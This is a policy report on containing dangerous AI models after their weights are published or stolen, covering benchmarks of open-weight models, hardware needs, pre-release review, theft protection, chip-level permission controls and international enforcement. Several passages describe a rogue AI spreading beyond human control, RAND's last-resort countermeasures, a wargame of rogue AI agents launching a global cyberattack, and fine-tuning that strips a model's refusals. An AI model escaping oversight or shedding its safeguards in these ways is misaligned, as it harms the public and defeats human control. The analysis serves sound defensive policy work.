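A thief usually has reason to keep a stolen copy secret, because it is worth more to sell or use while few people have it. This may give investigators some time to find the servers that hold it, but they lose that chance if the thief publishes the files.

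Shutting down a model that runs abroad depends on the government there. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. An American order could stop US companies from offering the model, but only the Chinese government could make Moonshot turn off its own service.

### How near the frontier open models are

Three large open-weight models came out within about five weeks. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of Large 4 in late October, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Moonshot AI had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Ergo came out on 1 December.

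Amazon (2026) compared all three with closed models, mostly in tests it ran itself. The figures below are the percentage of tasks each model completed on a single try. Claude Opus 4.8 is the older model that some of Anthropic's customers fell back on in June.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 60.1 |
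| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 30.1 | 65.2 | 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 70.2 | 9.0 |
| Amazon's private set of very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 72.6 | 5.7 |

On the first two tests, the best open model roughly matches Fable 5.2. On the very long tasks, it is more than 50 points behind, which matters because a damaging agent would probably have to work alone for hours. But all three open models beat Opus 4.8 on those tasks, so by December people could download a model that was better at long tasks than a closed model businesses had relied on in June.

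Amazon chose the tests and wants customers for Ergo. Scores also vary with the set-up. Mistral reports 41% for Large 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Amazon measured 30%.

### The hardware needed to run one

The main requirement is enough fast memory to hold the weights:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

All three are mixture-of-experts models. Large 4, for example, uses 49 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

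An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a server usually holds eight of these chips. The table includes 20% more memory than the weights need, to leave room for calculations in progress, and uses the earlier price of $3.38 per chip-hour.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Servers needed at 4 bits | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB | 1 | $27 |
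| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 TB | 1.1 TB | 0.55 TB | 2 | $54 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | 3 | $81 |

Real files are a little larger than the formula gives. Ergo's, for example, is 626 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding to 4 bits can make a model somewhat less accurate. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) says that model needs an eight-chip server with over a terabyte of memory, which fits the 8-bit version on newer chips.

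A household can't easily afford this, but a small company or a criminal gang can. Three H100 servers draw about 34 kilowatts with cooling, roughly as much as 28 American homes. The training run of 10²⁶ FLOP considered earlier needed 45 megawatts, more than a thousand times as much. A government that can spot a large training run from its power use is unlikely to spot someone running the finished model.

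### Why publish at all?

Open weights have benefits, including for security. Researchers can inspect the model, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later on the same version, which they can't do once a company retires a hosted model. Defenders can also check private code without sending it to another company. Mistral says security firms tested Large 4 on finding and repairing flaws, and that it handles legitimate defensive work without needless refusals. Mistral is promoting its own product, but a bank with secret source code has an obvious use for such a model.

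Open models help competition too. Any cloud company with enough chips can offer one, subject to the licence, so no seller can charge far more than the model costs to run. Amazon reports that its own programming test cost an average of $1.41 per task with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Independence may be the most persuasive benefit after June, when foreign customers lost Fable 5 because of a dispute they had no part in. A European hospital with its own copy of Large 4 would not have that problem. A local copy can also serve as a backup when officials shut down a hosted model.

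The hospital's independence and the gang's come from the same feature, however. No developer can publish weights that hospitals alone can keep running.

### Review before the weights go out

Review before publication is a regulator's last chance to keep a model contained. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security leaders and government authorities between the preview on 6 October and the release of the weights. The testing was Mistral's own decision, and the White House's voluntary framework does not cover open models.

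Mistral also kept training the model during those weeks, and it credits the extra reinforcement learning with "massive improvements" in coding and defensive cybersecurity. A tester who examined only the preview would have missed them. A licensing rule should therefore require tests of the exact files a company intends to publish.

A compute threshold might not trigger such a review. Franzen reports that Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips. At a rated speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, the training run used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would be above the EU's threshold but well below the American threshold of 10²⁶, and the later reinforcement learning is unlikely to have added enough to lift it over the American one.

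Moonshot tried to remove a dangerous ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro before release by cutting hacking-related training data, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch, says the company cut this data from both an intermediate training stage and the reinforcement learning. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the score fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, so most of the ability survived, and users can add the missing data back through fine-tuning.

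Mistral measured a 96.6% refusal rate on malicious cyber requests, the highest it found among open models, but an attacker who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

A reviewer also has to ask how much a release adds to what people can already download. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is better at attacking software than a new model, blocking the new one protects almost nobody. But applied to every release, this argument could justify a long series of small increases in capability, each adding little risk to the one before. A regulator could avoid that by setting an absolute limit, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and refusing publication of any model that exceeds it, whatever else is available. Below that limit, delaying publication by a few months would give defenders time to repair their software while preserving most of the benefits of openness.

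### Download sites, cloud companies and electricity

A site such as Hugging Face can remove a model's files after publication. This stops casual downloads and keeps newcomers away from a faulty version, so it is worth doing in the first hour. Removal can't recall existing copies, which users can share directly with one another.

Cloud companies can do more because many people who want an open model don't own the hardware to run it. Amazon sells access to Ergo through its Bedrock service and could withdraw that access much as Anthropic withdrew Fable. A customer who rents bare servers is harder to stop, because an order for three servers is ordinary and a provider that respects its customers' privacy doesn't inspect what they run. The provider could still check the identity of people who rent chips, keep records, and close an account when police link it to an attack.

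If investigators know which building houses a copy, they can cut the building's power. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, presents this as less damaging than the global measures it studies, provided that officials can identify specific targets. Cutting the grid connection is not enough, because data centres have batteries and diesel generators. Cutting all power would also shut down every other customer's servers in the building, so disconnecting only the suspect servers is better if the operator cooperates.

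### Protecting weights from theft

A developer can do far more before a theft than after one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a RAND scale with five levels of security. He wrote that in September 2024 no company met the third level, which would probably stop crime syndicates and dishonest employees. Stopping the most capable governments requires the fifth level. His assessment is more than two years old, but the top levels are still hard to reach for a company whose staff use the weights every day.

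Because the files are large, a company can slow their theft by capping outgoing traffic. Suppose a cluster sends text to 10,000 users at once, at 50 tokens a second each and about four bytes per token. That takes 16 megabits a second. A cap of 20 megabits a second would leave room for this traffic, but a thief who took over the whole connection would need six and a half days to copy 1.4 terabytes. Over a gigabit connection, it would take about three hours. A cap doesn't stop an employee from carrying the files out on a disk, so the company also needs guards and locked storage.

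Companies can also keep weights encrypted while chips use them, a technique called confidential computing. The newest chips support it, though the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that it probably isn't secure against every government.

### Chips that need permission

Controls built into chips might work even when nobody can find or persuade the person running a model. Proposed controls fall into a few types that do quite different things.

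A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip 4,000 kilometres away needs at least 40 milliseconds to receive the question and reply. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make a distant chip seem near. The check can expose smuggling, but it does not stop the chip from running.

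A permission system can stop a copy the developer does not control. The chip running it works only while it holds a signed, dated authorisation, and halts when that expires. No one has to reach the chip, which is useful if a thief has disconnected it. It is hard to choose how long each authorisation should last. A dangerous model could run for most of a month after an order to stop it if authorisations last 30 days, but if they last an hour, a fault at the issuing office could halt a large share of the world's AI chips within hours.

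A remote disabling command would be faster, but the owner could block it by disconnecting the chip.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, part of a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, proposes the permission approach, in which any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor". That is about 1,000 H100s at rated speed. The 24 chips that could run Kimi K3.1 Pro are far below this limit, so the proposal would restrict large training runs and services but not a small group with a downloaded model. A limit low enough to cover that group would also cover thousands of laboratories and ordinary businesses.

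Chips do not detect whether the calculations they perform belong to a dangerous model. To stop one copy, officials would have to shut down everything running on the suspect's chips or require much more intrusive monitoring.

The technology is also immature. According to the UN board, advanced on-chip verification would take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's chips. Expert estimates for a version that rival states could trust start at two years and tens of millions of dollars, and some experts think it is impossible. Tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors could go onto existing machines, but they measure only how heavily chips are used, not what they compute. Aguirre thinks firmware updates could add many controls to chips already in use, though he says robust ones need new hardware.

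Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, objects to switches of any kind. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which gave the US government a way to decrypt calls and turned out to have security flaws. He accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses them.

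Supporters can answer that Reber's argument is much weaker against a location check, which does not disable the chip. Nvidia has since developed optional location software itself. Supporters can also say that an openly documented control differs from a secret backdoor, which is why the UN board wants several countries to audit the hardware and software together. Leaving the choice to the owner makes sense for a lost phone, but the owner of a smuggled chip is the person the control is meant to stop.

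The hacking objection is harder to answer, because hospitals, banks and power companies use the same chips, and anyone who stole the signing key for a universal off switch could hold all of them to ransom. Foreign buyers would also worry about the US government using the switch, and might turn to Chinese chips, which the US could not control at all. Location checks look worth adopting now, but a universal off switch does not, at least until engineers can show that they can protect its keys from an attack by a hostile state.

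### RAND's last resorts

Vermeer considers a much worse case, in which an AI has spread around the world, humans no longer control it, and it threatens human survival or the US government. He looks for measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly and alone, and examines three.

| Option | Likely effect | Cost and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Highly uncertain, because buildings and equipment shield many devices | Widespread loss of power and communications, and possible nuclear retaliation |
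| Shutting down the global internet | Might slow the AI's spread but would not remove it, and probably could not be complete | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and other essential services |
| Specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down | Relatively more promising, but speculative | People might lose control of the tools too |

In one rough illustration, covering a tenth of the world's land with an electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 nuclear explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake the first explosions for an attack. Shutting down the internet would also be difficult, because it has few central points to switch off and most of its infrastructure is outside American control. People would also need the internet to coordinate their response.

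Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary and concludes that these tools are unlikely to be reliable. He recommends prevention, and planning with other countries before a crisis. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, so it is not evidence against disconnecting a known data centre. It does undermine the idea that governments could always fall back on larger-scale measures if local ones failed.

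Officials would also need to know who or what was behind an attack. In a RAND exercise, *Infinite Potential*, participants playing the president's senior security advisers faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. OpenAI was slow to trace the July break-in at Hugging Face, which was a small example of the problem.

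### Enforcement across borders

Several proposals would use the supply of chips to make other countries cooperate. Belfield suggests an international AI agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, that would certify each country's regulation of frontier training. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a country without certification could not import advanced chips. The agreement would start with a registry that gives every chip an identity, then add random audits and, later, controls on the chips themselves. Aguirre would also restrict exports to countries that stayed outside an international agreement.

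The chip supply chain offers considerable leverage because it depends on few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN board. Belfield points out that many steps in the chain have one to three suppliers, while each item on the main nuclear export list has at least six.

But refusing to supply new chips has no immediate effect on existing ones, and a country that expects a ban can stockpile chips or build its own factories. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to establish, and says the case for them would weaken if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduced the need for huge clusters. Even a successful agreement would mostly prevent future training runs, and could do little about an open model that already runs on three servers.

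The UN board's brief concerns how countries could check one another's claims. It lists audits, tamper-resistant software records, hardware checks and protection for whistleblowers. It also describes a system in which cloud companies confirm that a developer has notified a government before they give the developer access to large amounts of computing power. Developers might respond by renting data centres in countries outside the system. For the most sensitive work, rivals could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The brief gives the views of independent scientists, does not bind any government and does not address the politics.

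The United States and China have made only a little political progress. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that, according to China's account, AI should stay under human control. Voice of America reported that the Treasury secretary also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, which did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

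None of these accounts describes inspections, rules for chips or a duty to shut anything down. The incident channel may be the most useful result, because if a dangerous copy were running in a Chinese data centre, Washington could warn the Chinese government, the only one able to stop it. Neither side has announced a commitment to act on such a warning.
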